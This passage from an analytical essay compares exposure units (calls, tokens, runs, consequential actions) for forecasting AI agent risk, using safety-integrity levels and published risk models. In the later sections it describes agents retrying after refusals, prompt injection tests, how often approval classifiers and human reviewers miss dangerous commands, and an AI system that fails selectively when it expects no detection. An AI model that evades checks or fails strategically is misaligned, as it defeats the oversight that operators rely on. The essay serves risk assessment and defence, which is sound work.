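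Whether to count one event or 700 depends on what the analyst wants to predict. To estimate how often such attacks happen, the analyst counts one event and uses the number of comparable evaluations in which agents could have found each other as the exposure. The number of agents matters for predicting the size of an attack, because more agents can try more things at once. If OpenAI doubled the number of agents on one shared board, 1,400 might join the next attack, but the number of attacks would not necessarily double. Running twice as many separate evaluations would create twice as many opportunities for an attack to begin.

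As with the valves that all contained the same type of seal, a low average number of attacking agents per evaluation could mean that attacks are rare but involve hundreds of agents. OpenAI attributes the activity to one of several new research models, so results from different evaluations could also be correlated because they share a model.

The count also depends on the dates set for the incident. Redwood Research states that it took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI chose the period, 7 to 13 July. A longer period might include more agents or earlier episodes. Lin and colleagues' concern about operators' mileage applies here too, because OpenAI ran the agents, supplied the data and defined the incident.

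## The exposure terms in published AI risk models

Incident records describe harm that has already happened. To forecast losses from a new AI system, analysts build risk models, which combine estimates of how often something can go wrong with estimates of what it costs. Many of these models share a pattern, which is the formula from the first section with the size of the loss added:

annual loss = n × p × c × s

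Here n is the exposure for a year, p is the probability of failure at each opportunity, c is the probability that a failure causes harm, and s is the average loss when it does. The models differ most in n, which can be a number of images, attacks, decisions or agent actions, depending on the model. One formula omits n.

### Safety integrity levels for image classifiers

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, used the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508 to show how far machine learning was from the reliability of certified systems. The best image classifiers of the time identified somewhat under 90 per cent of test images correctly on the first guess, and well over 90 per cent within five guesses. Lohn first compared their error rates with the standard's per-use levels and put them in the lowest, SIL 1, which allows up to one failure in ten uses. Only the five-guess result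 meets that limit, since more than one in ten first guesses was wrong.

He then made the comparison per hour:

failures per hour = n × p

Here n is the number of images per hour. The formula has no c or s, so every wrong label counts as a dangerous failure. A classifier that processes ten images a second can fail 36,000 times an hour. To stay below one failure in 1,000 hours, the weakest level that Lohn lists for aviation, it would need an accuracy of 0.99999997. With an error rate of 2 per cent, it would make 720 errors an hour, 72 million times the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵.

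The same classifier is therefore in the SIL 1 band when failures are measured per demand, but far too unreliable when they are measured per hour. IEC 61508 requires the hourly measure here, because its per-demand levels are for functions that have to act no more than about once a year. But the hourly figure is too harsh. A car's camera records the same pedestrian in dozens of images, and the car may brake in time even if the classifier gets several of them wrong. Each pedestrian is one demand, so it is better to count pedestrians than images. Lohn makes the related point that a whole function can be more reliable than its parts.

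The risk models of 2025 and 2026 discussed below don't use SIL bands and mostly estimate losses directly. Lohn's per-use comparison still gives a similar result for some newer systems. For example, the strict failure rates that Broadwater measured for Gemma and GPT-OSS would also fall in the SIL 1 band.

### Attacks and attackers

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, count attempted attacks. For each type of cyberattack, they estimate the number of attackers a, the attempts k that each makes in a year, the probability that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack:

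annual loss = (a × k) × (p₁ × p₂ × …) × s

Suppose 200 groups each make five attempts a year. The attack has three steps, which succeed 50, 40 and 20 per cent of the time, and a success costs the victim $1 million. These invented figures give 1,000 attempts, 40 successes and a loss of $40 million a year. Now suppose an AI model doubles the number of groups, doubles the attempts per group and raises the success rate of the last step to 40 per cent. The loss rises eightfold to $320 million a year. The increase in attempts accounts for a factor of four, and the higher success rate accounts for the remaining factor of two. A test that measured only how well the model performs the last step would miss the increase in attempts.

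Murray and colleagues first estimate the loss without AI, so they would attribute $280 million of this total to the AI model. Their n doesn't depend on ordinary use. If twice as many people ask the model to write letters, the forecast stays the same, which is reasonable for deliberate attacks. They also want the method to cover loss of control over AI systems, where an analyst would have to decide what replaces the attackers.

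Murray and colleagues make an exposure mistake when they compare AI with aviation. They convert the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours into one per 114,155 aircraft-years. That figure is a billion divided by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, so it assumes that an aircraft flies continuously. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to log a billion hours.

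### From jailbreaking time to annual risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. Their calculation starts with a red team that tries to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests. For each red team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. When a member's account would be banned, the developer instead adds the time it would take to get around the ban.

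This result is a rate of harmful requests per hour of effort, which isn't yet a risk. To get a risk, the developer needs two more estimates: how long novices are willing to spend on an attempt, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. Safeguards use up some of that time. In its simplest form, the calculation is

successful attempts a year = n × average of S(t)

where n is the number of attempts a year and S(t) is the probability of success for someone willing to spend time t. Suppose 100 novices try each year, of whom 80 give up after four weeks and 20 after 26 weeks. All the figures below are invented:

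| | Success among those who stop at 4 weeks | Success among those who stop at 26 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.18 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0 | 0.45% | 0.09 |

The safeguards halve the risk from the assistant, mainly by discouraging impatient people. Clymer and colleagues then subtract the risk that would exist anyway and attribute the remaining 0.07 successes a year to the assistant.

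The exposure unit is an attempt, defined as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Someone who asks one dangerous question and gives up doesn't count. If the developer lowered the threshold to two days, n would rise and the average chance of success would fall. Combining n from one definition with a success rate from the other would give a wrong risk estimate.

Attempts are also not independent if attackers share what they learn. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks any request, evasion becomes easier for everyone. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release and commits to correcting the deployment within a set period, which Clymer and colleagues take to be one month for illustration. Like the time between proof tests, that month limits how long a fault can last. If the safeguards failed completely for a month,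 successes would occur at the unprotected rate of 0.18 a year, or 0.015 for the month.

### A loss formula without a count

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, leave out n:

loss = p × c × s

The paper derives the loss per decision and focuses on c, the probability that a failure takes effect before anyone stops it. In its example, a lender's AI system handles 1,000 applications a month. It fails on 3 per cent of them, 85 per cent of those failures take effect, and each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. The loss is $1,275 per decision, which multiplied by the number of applications is $1.275 million a month. With human review, only 15 per cent of failures take effect, and the loss falls to $225 per decision, or $225,000 a month.

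Without n, the formula leaves out one of the main effects of automation, that an organisation can do more. If the automated lender handled 10,000 applications a month and the lender with human review still handled 1,000, their monthly losses would be $12.75 million and $225,000, a ratio of 57. The per-decision formula gives a ratio of 5.7.

An unstated unit can also change unnoticed. Srivastava and Sah apply the formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They set $440 million equal to p × 0.9 × $500 million and conclude that p was about 0.98 "per deployment event". The unit has changed from a decision to a software release. The 0.9 is their rating of how automated the system was, and the $500 million is an estimate of the most the firm could have lost, not the average loss.

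More seriously, the calculation treats a single loss as an average. If p were 0.98 and c were 0.9, 88 per cent of Knight's releases would have ended in disaster. If the firm had made 100 releases without trouble before this one (an invented number), a reasonable estimate would be about one disaster in 100 releases. Srivastava and Sah do recognise the need for such counts, and their research plan calls for data on the deployments that incidents come from.

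### Fixing the unit

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, keeps the same three factors but requires analysts to fix one exposure unit before they estimate any of them. The unit can be a request, a session, a transaction or a decision. Analysts must also state the unit and denominator of every rate or loss.

R-BED separates five quantities that people easily confuse. Suppose a company pays $50 million in refunds a year, and an AI agent influences $10 million of that. The agent fails in 500 decisions, 50 of those failures cause harm, and the company loses $5,000 more than it would have without the agent. Several of these numbers could be reported as the company's "exposure", but only the $5,000 is the extra loss due to AI.

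Fixing the unit doesn't remove the need for conversions. In R-BED's invented example of a refund agent, testers hide instructions in notes that the agent reads, and 3 of 20 notes lead it to attempt a refund above its limit. The company then adds a separate check on the server. Testers force 60 attempts and none gets through, which puts the upper bound on the check's failure probability at 6 per cent. Srivastava records this bound as the remaining risk per forced attempt. In IEC 61508 terms, it is a probability of failure on demand, so the company still needs a demand rate to forecast losses. With 100,000 sessions a year and a hidden instruction in one of every 1,000, the agent would read 100 such notes, attempt 15 forbidden refunds and complete at most about 0.9.

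The company in the example then runs a pilot on 5 per cent of customer requests. This cuts n by a factor of 20 but leaves p and c unchanged. Srivastava therefore doesn't accept a percentage limit as protection against a serious harm and also requires a tested control that blocks the route to that harm.

### Counting actions when review capacity is limited

R-BED gives a loss per unit of exposure. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, puts the annual count into the formula itself:

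annual loss = N × q × (1 − d) × l

N is the number of eligible actions a year, q the share that are unsafe, d the share of unsafe actions that a control stops in time, and l the loss from each unsafe action that isn't stopped in time. These correspond to n, p, 1 − c and s, respectively. The paper presents R-BED as its author's own framework, and R-BED builds on the formula from Srivastava and Sah, so the three papers don't independently support one another.

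Take an agent that makes 1,000 refunds a day, of which 1 per cent are unsafe and cost $200 each. That is 365,000 actions and 3,650 unsafe ones a year, for an annual loss of $730,000. Reviewers can check 600 actions a day, chosen at random, and they recognise 85 per cent of the unsafe ones they see. They therefore stop 0.6 × 0.85 = 51 per cent of all unsafe actions, which reduces the loss to $357,700. The table applies the same assumptions to other volumes:

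| Actions a day | Share reviewed | Unsafe actions stopped | Annual loss without review | Annual loss with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 85% | $219,000 | $32,850 |
| 600 | 100% | 85% | $438,000 | $65,700 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 51% | $730,000 | $357,700 |
| 1,644 | 36% | 31% | $1,200,120 | $827,820 |

The first and last rows are Srivastava's pilot and proposed expansion. Volume rises 5.5-fold and the loss 25-fold, because reviewers can't keep up. Each additional daily action adds about $110 to the annual loss when volume is below 600 actions a day, and $730 when it is above that.

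An unsafe action is a demand on the reviewers, and 1 − d is their probability of failure on demand. This probability rises from 15 to 49 per cent as the agent goes from 600 to 1,000 actions a day, so analysts can't apply a human reviewer's failure probability from a low-volume pilot to a high-volume deployment. A shutdown valve, by contrast, is more likely to work on demand when demands are frequent.

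Under Srivastava's rules for evidence, a company can claim credit for a control only if it has planted unsafe actions in live traffic and measured how many the control caught, at the proposed volume or with a justified adjustment. If the control catches all of 59 planted actions, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the control catches at least 95 per cent of unsafe actions. Waiting for unsafe actions to occur naturally would take longer. If 1 per cent of actions were unsafe, the company would need 7,211 actions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing 59 unsafe ones.

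### Exposure as reach

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, take their formula from banking. A bank calculates its expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the share of the money it would not recover, times the amount owed at default. Bankers call that amount "exposure at default". Nagaraj and Lee, both Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, replace it with the "blast radius" of an AI agent, meaning the records, accounts, systems or dollars that an action can reach:

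expected harm per session = [1 − (1 − h)^T] × m × (1 − ψ) × R

Here h is the probability that a tool call is harmful, T is the number of consequential tool calls in a session, m is the magnitude of the harm, ψ is the share that the company can undo, and R is the reach.

In this formula, T counts the opportunities to fail within a session. R measures reach, which determines how much a failure can damage, so it belongs to s. An annual forecast also requires the number of sessions.

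The term with T gives the chance of at least one harmful call, not the expected number of such calls. If h is 1 in 10,000, doubling T from 50 to 100 raises that chance from 0.499 to 0.995 per cent, which is slightly less than double. Nagaraj and Lee write that the increase is more than proportional, which contradicts their formula.

Mixing up opportunity and reach can cause much larger errors. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 sessions a month, leaks data in one of every 10,000 sessions, and can reach 5,000 customer records. Each leak exposes all of them and costs $10 per record, or $50,000.

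| Calculation | Monthly loss |
|---|---|
| Correct: 1,000 sessions × 1/10,000 × 5,000 records × $10 | $5,000 |
| Records used in place of sessions: 5,000 × 1/10,000 × $10 | $5 |
| Reach counted twice: 1,000 × 1/10,000 × 5,000 × $50,000 | $25 million |

Multiplying opportunity by reach is correct, as the first row shows, as long as each is counted once. The third row is wrong because the $50,000 already includes all 5,000 records. R-BED has a rule against this kind of double counting, although it also uses "exposure" in both senses. Its loss formula uses exposure as the unit for counting failures, while its monitoring rules use it as a rating of how widely harm could spread, from 1 (narrow) to 4 (broad). R-BED never multiplies those ratings.

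Even when each term appears once, multiplying averages can understate the risk if the terms rise together. An attacker who tricks an agent into a harmful action may also give it wider access and hide the evidence. Suppose 3 per cent of sessions are under attack, with a 10 per cent chance of a leak and a reach of 1,000 records. The other 97 per cent have a 0.1 per cent chance and a reach of ten records. The true average is 3.0 leaked records per session. Multiplying the average probability of a leak (0.4 per cent) by the average reach (40 records) gives 0.16, about a nineteenth of the true average.

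In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Nagaraj and Lee found that the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages. Averaging the reach only over sessions in which a failure causes harm corrects this. R-BED's formula defines severity this way.

### The objection of false precision

All the inputs to the annual loss of $357,700 are invented, though the figure looks exact. Srivastava uses the same inputs and a tolerable loss of $300,000 a year to calculate a limit of 920.96 actions a day. The limit would be about 715 if 2 per cent of actions were unsafe instead of 1 per cent, and about 1,332 if half a per cent were. Srivastava notes that the limit holds only under the stated assumptions and that the check doesn't test the share of unsafe actions or the loss from each.

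A broader objection, familiar from the dispute over DO-178C, is that nobody can measure p for software accurately enough to use it in a formula. Lohn cites that standard and the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which states that historical data can't provide the failure probability of a single software function. Lohn still uses failure rates as a rough guide to orders of magnitude.

Multiplying uncertain numbers gives a result more uncertain than any of them. Suppose experts know each of four factors to within a factor of ten either way, with 90 per cent confidence. If their errors are independent and log-normally distributed, the product is uncertain by a factor of 100 either way at the same confidence, and its mean is about 50 times its median. The expected loss then depends mainly on extreme values, which the experts know least about. If the experts are wrong in the same direction on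 every factor, the error can be much larger.

Safety cases have a similar weakness. The outline by Clymer and colleagues rests on eleven lowest-level claims, one of which is that the test requests resemble real ones. If the claims were independent and each had a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all eleven were true would be 57 per cent. A false claim wouldn't necessarily make the assistant dangerous, but it would leave a gap in the safety argument.

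Murray and colleagues reply that vague forecasts are worse. If a company predicts that AI will "significantly" increase cyber damage, no later figure can prove it wrong. If it predicts a tenfold increase and annual damage stays flat, it has to revise its model. Numerical estimates also make it clear where experts disagree, and regulators can compare the estimates with a limit. To avoid false precision, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each factor. They then run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw random values from those ranges, to produce a distribution of losses instead of a single figure.

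Ranges show uncertainty, but they are only as reliable as the experts' judgement. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to check the ranges against. They also propose using language models as estimators, because so few people know both AI and the risk being estimated. R-BED goes further by letting analysts decline to give a number. If the evidence is too thin, they record the risk as unresolved, which blocks full deployment where the possible harm is severe or irreversible.

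Forecasts of frequent events can be tested sooner. Twenty years without a large biological attack would show only that the rate is probably below 0.15 a year. In the refund example, reviewers would find about 150 unsafe actions in a month. If they do recognise 85 per cent of the unsafe actions they see, that count is enough to estimate the share of unsafe actions to within about 16 per cent.

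## Which unit fits which part of a deployed AI system

The refund is the obvious exposure unit for Srivastava's refund agent, because every refund moves money. Most agents, though, spend a long time reading, searching and drafting before they do anything that could harm someone. An analyst can count all of that activity or only the few steps that change something outside the system.

A hypothetical company's agents make 10,000 runs a day. Each run lasts half an hour and includes 40 calls, 200,000 tokens and two consequential actions. If one in 100,000 consequential actions is unsafe, the agents take 7.3 million consequential actions a year, 73 of them unsafe.

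| Unit | Count per day | Unsafe actions per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 400,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Tokens | 2 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| Agent-hours | 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Runs | 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Consequential actions | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

All five rates predict 73 unsafe actions next year if nothing changes, but a useful unit also has to give good predictions when something changes. Harm should grow with the number of units, and the operator has to be able to log that number. The rate should stay the same when the product changes but the danger doesn't. A restriction that makes the system safer should lower the count by about as much as it lowers the risk.

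### Three changes to the deployment

The next table shows three changes to the original deployment, each made on its own. In the first, a new model does the same work with half the tokens. In the second, customers ask for half as many runs. In the third, the company removes write access from 90 per cent of runs, so those agents can still read and draft but can't take consequential actions. The share of consequential actions that are unsafe stays at 1 in 100,000.

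| | Half the tokens | Half the runs | No write access in 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual unsafe actions a year | 73 | 36.5 | 7.3 |
| Forecast from calls | 73 | 36.5 | 73 |
| Forecast from tokens | 36.5 | 36.5 | 73 |
| Forecast from agent-hours | 73 | 36.5 | 73 |
| Forecast from runs | 73 | 36.5 | 73 |
| Forecast from consequential actions | 73 | 36.5 | 7.3 |

Halving the number of runs can't distinguish between the units, because it halves the other counts too. If the company did the same work in half as many runs, the forecast from runs would fall to 36.5, but the company would still have 73 unsafe actions. The forecast in the agent-hours row is based on the assumption that a run still takes half an hour with fewer tokens. If the time fell in proportion to the tokens, that forecast would also drop to 36.5.

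Consequential actions work best as the unit here partly because the example assumes a fixed risk per consequential action. That assumption is reasonable for an agent whose mistakes do no damage until it pays, deletes or sends something. But it would fail if, for example, the new model used fewer tokens because it checked its work less, and the unsafe share doubled to 2 in 100,000. Unsafe actions would then rise to 146 a year while the token count fell by half. The action count wouldn't reflect the increase either, so the company would have to measure the unsafe share again.

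The effect of the third change also depends on which runs lose access. The table assumes that those runs took as many consequential actions as the others. If they only wrote reports, the company would still have 20,000 consequential actions a day and the same risk as before. In either case, it could truthfully say it had restricted 90 per cent of its runs, and the action count would show whether the restriction had any effect.

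A restriction also has to stay at the level the operator set. *RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. When an agent exceeds one of the monitor's softer limits, the monitor holds the call, sends the agent feedback and multiplies the limit by 1.5. An agent that started with a limit of 20 calls would have a limit of about 152 after exceeding it five times.

### How product changes move the other counts

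Tokens are the easiest unit to log but the least stable. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each. On average, the largest run of a problem used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The gap remained on problems that every model solved, so it comes more from the models' behavior than from the difficulty of the problems.

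Most of these tokens are text that the agent has already read. In the agent framework that Bai and colleagues used, every call includes the full history of the run. If each call adds the same amount of text, a run of 40 calls processes 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 times that amount. Two runs of 20 calls process 210 times that amount each, or 420 in total. Splitting the run in two would therefore cut token use by almost half without removing any calls or actions.

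The definition of a token can also change between models. According to Anthropic, the same input can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens with Claude Opus 4.7 as with its predecessor, because the newer model divides text differently. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) found that one input produced 7,335 tokens with the newer model and 5,039 with the older one, 1.46 times as many. That increase would lower the invented company's failure rate per token by 31 per cent without making its agents any safer. Token use can also fall. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes an early tester who credited the model with "cutting token usage in half".

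The number of calls depends on how people write their requests. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that replacing a full task specification with a plain description raised token use by 29.7 per cent and the number of turns to success by 16.4 per cent. If the invented company's customers became that much vaguer, and calls rose in line with turns, the per-call rate would predict 85 unsafe actions a year. The true number would still be 73 if vagueness only made the agents search longer, but it might well be higher, because an agent with unclear instructions can also do the wrong thing.

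A faster model needs fewer agent-hours for the same work. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports a mode that is 2.5 times as fast. At that speed, a half-hour run spent entirely on writing text would take 12 minutes, and the estimate from the hourly rate would fall from 73 unsafe actions a year to 29.

Runs are a steadier unit if the operator defines them by task. Some logs start a new record whenever a person steps in, and a change of settings can merge those records. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under its newer permission setting than under the old default. If the invented company counted each uninterrupted stretch as a run, such a change could leave it with a ninth as many runs for the same work. The old rate per run would then predict eight unsafe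 actions a year.

### Which actions to count

Consequential actions need a definition before anyone can log them. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, argues that "the unit of risk is the action" and sorts actions into seven classes: reading, adding data, changing data reversibly, destroying data, small payments, large payments and commitments to outside parties. A program assigns the class from the tool's formal specification, regardless of the agent's stated intentions. If an action fits several classes and one of them is a commitment, it counts as a commitment. For example, a bank transfer that also notifies the supplier is a commitment, because the company can't cancel it alone.

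*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses eight classes derived from tool names and arguments, and scores reversible reads as zero for irreversibility. This method is easy to apply to existing logs, but a tool called "update_record" might correct a spelling mistake or change the account that receives a salary. Srivastava's R-BED framework grades reversibility directly, in four classes from no external effect to irreversible, and the operator sets the class at which a person must approve the action.

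Under all of these schemes, actions that count the same can differ in their effects. An agent can delete 1,000 records with 1,000 commands or with one, so switching to the single command would cut the count by a factor of 1,000 even though the same records were deleted. Chen found that the reserve capital needed before agents could use half of their authority varied by a factor of 22 across four test environments, which included database changes, refunds and airline bookings. Separate counts for refunds, deletions and external messages are therefore more useful than one total, and the number of records or dollars at risk belongs in the severity term.

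A payment limit gives agents, or the people who manipulate them, a reason to split payments. Chen lets payments up to a fixed cap through without charge. With a cap of $100, a single refund of $1,000 would need a person's approval, while ten refunds of $100 would each count as small. Chen cites a companion paper for a proof that splitting doesn't help within one shared budget. An operator without such a mechanism would need to limit the total as well as each payment.

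A count of consequential actions can also miss harm. An agent that only gives advice takes no such actions by this definition, but a doctor or an engineer may act on its bad advice. For such a system, the nearest equivalent is the number of decisions people base on its answers, which is much harder to log.

Against the four tests, the units compare as follows:

| Unit | Harm grows with it | Operator can log it | Rate survives product changes | Restrictions move it with the risk |
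|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | If replies do the harm | Yes | Often not | Only if they remove calls |
| Tokens | Weakly | Yes, from billing | No | Rarely |
| Agent-hours | If danger builds with time | Yes, if subagents are included | No, speed changes it | Only if they shorten operation |
| Runs | If runs stay similar | Yes, if the operator starts them | If the definition stays fixed | Only if they remove runs |
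| Consequential actions | Yes, for each type of action | After classification | Unless tools bundle or split actions | Yes |

The choice of unit also depends on who keeps the logs. The company that runs the agents knows where each run starts and ends, but Anthropic, which supplies the model, can't reliably link its customers' calls into sessions. A supplier may therefore have to count tool calls where its customer could count runs.

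### Three demand modes in one deployment

The agent, the check on its actions and the switch that stops it correspond to the three modes in IEC 61508. The agent resembles a continuously operating plant, or the control function that keeps the plant running, because its own actions can cause an accident even when no outside event calls for a response. An hourly frequency most closely matches the standard's measure for this mode.

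The invented company has to choose between clock hours and agent-hours. Its 73 unsafe actions a year come to 0.0083 per clock hour for the whole deployment. Because an average of 208 agents run at once, the rate per agent-hour is 0.00004. The SIL 1 limit is 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, so the company would exceed it by a factor of four using agent-hours and by a factor of more than 800 using clock hours. The limit applies only if the company relies on the agent to keep something safe. Otherwise the agent is part of the plant, and its unsafe actions are demands on whatever protects the outside world.

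An approval check is a person or program that reviews each of the agent's consequential actions before it takes effect and should stop the unsafe ones. The check screens 7.3 million actions a year, but only the 73 unsafe ones are demands, because it should let the rest through. With 73 demands a year, the check resembles a safety function in high-demand mode.

Suppose the company can tolerate 0.01 unsafe actions a year, or one in 100 years. Then

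required probability of failure on demand = 0.01 / 73 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴

The check may miss at most one unsafe action in 7,300, which is in the SIL 3 band for failures on demand. The hourly target, 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, is in the SIL 1 band and is the same as for Lundteigen and colleagues' flare drum.

Which of these measures fits an AI check depends on whether it fails by entering a lasting state or by making new errors on individual demands. A program that crashes and lets everything through is in a lasting state, which an hourly measure can describe. Even if it never misjudged an action, it could be in that state for only 72 minutes a year before the expected number of missed unsafe actions exceeded 0.01. A company can avoid this failure by making actions wait whenever the check isn't working. A program that never crashes but misjudges some actions can make a new error on any demand, and only the probability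 of failure on demand captures that.

Dividing misses by screened actions would hide almost any weakness. A check that misses 11 per cent of unsafe actions fails on about one demand in nine and lets about eight unsafe actions through each year. Eight misses in 7.3 million screened actions is a rate of about one in 900,000, which looks excellent.

Logs can lead to the same mistake. RATION's monitor adds a call to its totals only after the call has run, so the totals omit blocked calls. That suits a spending limit. But if the invented company kept only such totals, it would see about eight unsafe actions a year and might conclude that its agent was nine times safer than it is. Without the check, all 73 unsafe actions would run. An operator needs to log both what the agent tried to do and what it did.

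The low-demand part of the system is the emergency shutdown, which stops all the agents at once. If the company expects to need it once in ten years and accepts a failed shutdown once in 1,000 years, its PFDavg can be at most 0.01. If software updates silently disable the shutdown once every five years on average, yearly proof tests give a PFDavg of about λτ/2 = 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1, which is ten times too high. Monthly tests lower it to about 0.008. The test has to stop agents that are running, because a control panel might show a green light even when the shutdown is disabled.

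That calculation depends on how often an emergency arises and how long ago someone last tested the shutdown switch, not on the number of calls or actions. The shutdown's demand mode can still change if the check in front of it changes. If the company used the shutdown whenever unsafe actions got past a check that misses 11 per cent of them, the shutdown would face eight demands a year and be in high-demand mode. If the check met the target, the shutdown would face one demand a century.

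### How many dangerous commands approval checks miss

The target of one miss in 7,300 is far beyond what published tests have shown. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with a classifier, a model that reviews the agent's tool calls. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, although approving it did nothing dangerous.

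The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, and the classifier stopped 937. In the invented deployment, these rates would give:

| Check | Share missed | Unsafe actions a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73 |
| Human testers | 86.4% | 63 |
| Classifier | 11.0% | 8 |
| Either may block | 10.4% | 7.6 |
| Target | 0.014% | 0.01 |

The fourth row comes from Anthropic's head-to-head counts. People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so both missed 110. If people's errors had been independent of the classifier's, people would have stopped about 16. Two checks in a row therefore gave slightly less protection than expected from multiplying their miss rates, as with pumps that share a cause of failure.

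People also got worse over a session, stopping about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's performance stayed the same. For a human check, then, the company has to count both unsafe actions, which are the demands, and harmless actions, which wear down the reviewer's attention and raise the chance of a miss. Sending reviewers fewer harmless actions could make them more reliable.

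Anthropic sells the product it tested, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. These limits matter much more when comparing the classifier with people than when comparing it with the target. To meet the target, the classifier would need to cut its miss rate by a factor of about 800. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it had done so, the company would need to plant about 21,900 unsafe actions and have the classifier catch every one. Seeing that many in normal operation would take 300 years.

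An attack on an agent isn't necessarily a demand on its check. Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against agents protected by the classifier and a scan for malicious instructions in what the agent read. But without any permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce 0.65 successes, so the chance of seeing none without the classifier was about 50 per cent. The test is therefore very weak evidence about the classifier, though it is good evidence about the models. A test with planted dangerous commands is more informative about the classifier because every command is a demand on it.

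Some actions never reach the classifier at all. Cursor, which makes programming software, reports that its classifier needs to review only a small share of agent actions, because lists of permitted commands and isolated test environments already cover many of them. That saves time, but each exemption adds to the overall miss rate:

overall miss rate = b + (1 − b) × m

Here b is the share of unsafe actions that bypass the classifier and m is the share it misses among those it sees. If 5 per cent bypass a classifier that misses 11 per cent, the overall miss rate is 15.5 per cent. Even a perfect classifier couldn't meet the target if more than one unsafe action in 7,300 bypassed it.

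Agents may also try again after a refusal. Chen tested three models on a live database and found that they differed in how many further actions they proposed after the system denied one. If a classifier misses 11 per cent of attempts independently, an agent that makes three attempts gets at least one through 30 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts probably aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks a command once will usually block it again. But Cursor looked for cases that its classifier allowed on some tries and blocked on others, which is the weakness that retries exploit. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

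### When less use buys proportionate safety

In the invented deployment, halving the number of runs halved the unsafe actions because each action carried an independent risk. But if the model itself has a flaw, every copy shares it, just as all 1,000 valves had the same type of seal.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a harmful disposition, a tendency that training has left in every copy. If it has the disposition, it fails once in a million consequential actions. If it doesn't, it never fails. The chance of at least one failure in n actions is

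P(at least one failure) = 0.01 × [1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^n]

| Actions | Chance of a failure | After halving use | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.095% | 0.049% | 49% |
| 1 million | 0.63% | 0.39% | 38% |
| 10 million | 1.00% | 0.99% | 0.7% |
| 100 million | 1.00% | 1.00% | Almost none |

At 100,000 actions, halving use nearly halves the risk. At 100 million, a model with the disposition will almost certainly fail even if the company halves its use, so the risk is roughly the chance that the model has the disposition. The company's 7.3 million actions a year already put the risk close to that level. Halving them would lower the chance of a failure by 2.5 per cent, and removing write access from 90 per cent of runs would lower it by only 48 per cent.

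The expected number of failures still falls in proportion to use. At 100 million actions, a 1 per cent chance of about 100 failures gives an expected number of one, and halving use lowers it to 0.5. If each failure costs a customer $200, the expected number is the right measure, and cutting use reduces expected harm proportionately at any volume. If the first failure would be a catastrophe, the chance of at least one matters more, and for a heavily used model the company gains more by lowering the 1 per cent than by limiting actions.

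Small pilots provide little evidence about such a flaw. After 100,000 actions without a failure, the chance that the model has the disposition falls only from 1 per cent to 0.91 per cent. After 7.3 million, it is about 7 in a million. The exposure unit for this risk is the model version, because the company loses that reassurance when it replaces the model. If the company adopted ten new models in a year, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a harmful disposition, the chance that at least one had it would be 9.6 per cent.

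Reducing use can also improve safety more than proportionately when the misbehaviour comes from people. In Srivastava's framework for choosing pilots, a customer gains 2 from undetected abuse of a refund system, loses 3 if detected and gains 0.3 from honesty. Abuse is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below (2 − 0.3)/(2 + 3) = 34 per cent. With the same review capacity as in his earlier refund example, reviewers would detect 31 per cent of abuse at 1,644 cases a day, but 36 per cent at 1,400. Cutting volume by 15 per cent would therefore remove the incentive to cheat for customers who weigh these gains and losses.

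The number of actions does not predict the probability of failure for an AI system that chooses when to fail, because that probability depends on what the system expects to gain or whether it expects detection. Such a system could behave well in millions of routine actions and fail in the one where failure does the most damage.

### Where the rejected units work better

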